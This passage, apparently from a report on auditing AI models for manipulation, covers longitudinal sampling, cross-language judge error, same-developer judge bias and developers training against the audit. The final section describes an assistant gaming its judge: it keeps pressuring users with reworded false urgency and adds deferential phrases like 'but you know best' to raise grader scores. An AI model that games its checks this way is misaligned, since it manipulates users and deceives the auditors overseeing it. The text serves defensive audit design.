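Suppose the fund's assistant mentions the fund's returns in passing once a week for three months, while helping the user with a household budget. Each conversation looks harmless. Sharma and colleagues looked at each interaction separately, so they couldn't have seen a pattern like this. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns too.

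A random sample of conversations makes the problem worse. If the auditor samples 1% of them, the chance that the sample includes both of any two conversations from the same user is one in 10,000. Picking users at random and reading each one's full history for the period would be better. The auditor can then record how often the assistant brings up the fund without being asked, and whether the user's questions change over time.

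Following people over time requires linking each person's conversations, which makes the person easier to identify. Each study in Anthropic's trial used its own random sample, and the company says it would have to reconsider its privacy rules before supporting research that links them. As a compromise, the operator could link the conversations itself and give the auditor only the counts for each user.

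### Other languages and cultures

A codebook that works in English may fail in a language where polite speech sounds submissive in translation. The judge in the Claude.ai study already made mistakes about hierarchy. In many of the conversations it flagged for severe authority projection, the roles were reversed, with users telling Claude to call them "Master".

Suppose false urgency is equally common in the fund's English and Hindi conversations, at one in 1,000, but the judge's specificity is 99% in English and 97% in Hindi. The judge would flag 1.1% of the English conversations and 3.1% of the Hindi ones. Without human labels in both languages, the auditor would wrongly report that false urgency is more common in Hindi.

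Topics also vary by language. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about caring for elderly relatives. Appeals to family duty might be more common in those languages, and labellers who know the culture are better able to judge when such an appeal is fair. The audit should report results for each language separately and list the languages it hasn't tested.

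### Judges from the same developer

In the Claude.ai study, one Claude model screened conversations with Claude and another judged them. Claude also helped write the codebook by asking a researcher how they would rate invented examples. If Anthropic's training has taught these models to treat a certain kind of flattery as normal, the judge may miss the flattery it is supposed to find.

Nobody should assume family bias without testing for it, though. In Fiedler's study, Google's Gemma 4 was much worse at marking biology answers from an older Gemma model (0.18 on his quality scale) than answers from Alibaba's Qwen (0.53). Mistral Large, from a different developer, showed nearly the same gap (0.09 and 0.38), so the cause was probably something about the older Gemma's answers that made them harder to mark, rather than family bias.

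An audit can catch some of the judges' mistakes with little extra work by using judges from two or three developers and having people read the cases on which they disagree. This misses mistakes that all the judges make, so people also need to label some cases on which the judges agree. Ideally, those people shouldn't work for the company under audit or know which assistant they are reading.

### When developers train against the audit

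If a developer uses the judge's labels to train the next version of the assistant to get fewer flags, the assistant may learn to keep pressuring users while avoiding the wording that the judge recognises. For example, it might replace "The offer closes on Friday" with "Many savers like to have this settled before the weekend."

Sharma and colleagues noticed a weakness of this kind in the model that graded replies in their preference-model experiment. It sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase to everything, which would improve its score without necessarily giving users any more say.

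The correction for prevalence can't detect this change, because it relies on the old error rates. Suppose false urgency still occurs in one conversation in 1,000, but the judge catches only 30% of cases after training, down from 90% before. An auditor who still uses 90% will estimate a rate of about one in 3,000 and report that the problem has shrunk by two thirds.

Dobi and colleagues account for a milder version of the problem in Pinterest's system by regularly comparing the judge's labels with people's on new samples. An auditor should repeat this comparison after every update to the assistant. It would also help to keep a second codebook and a set of human-labelled conversations that the developer never sees. If the flag rate falls on the developer's check but not on the hidden one, the assistant has probably learned to pass the developer's check.
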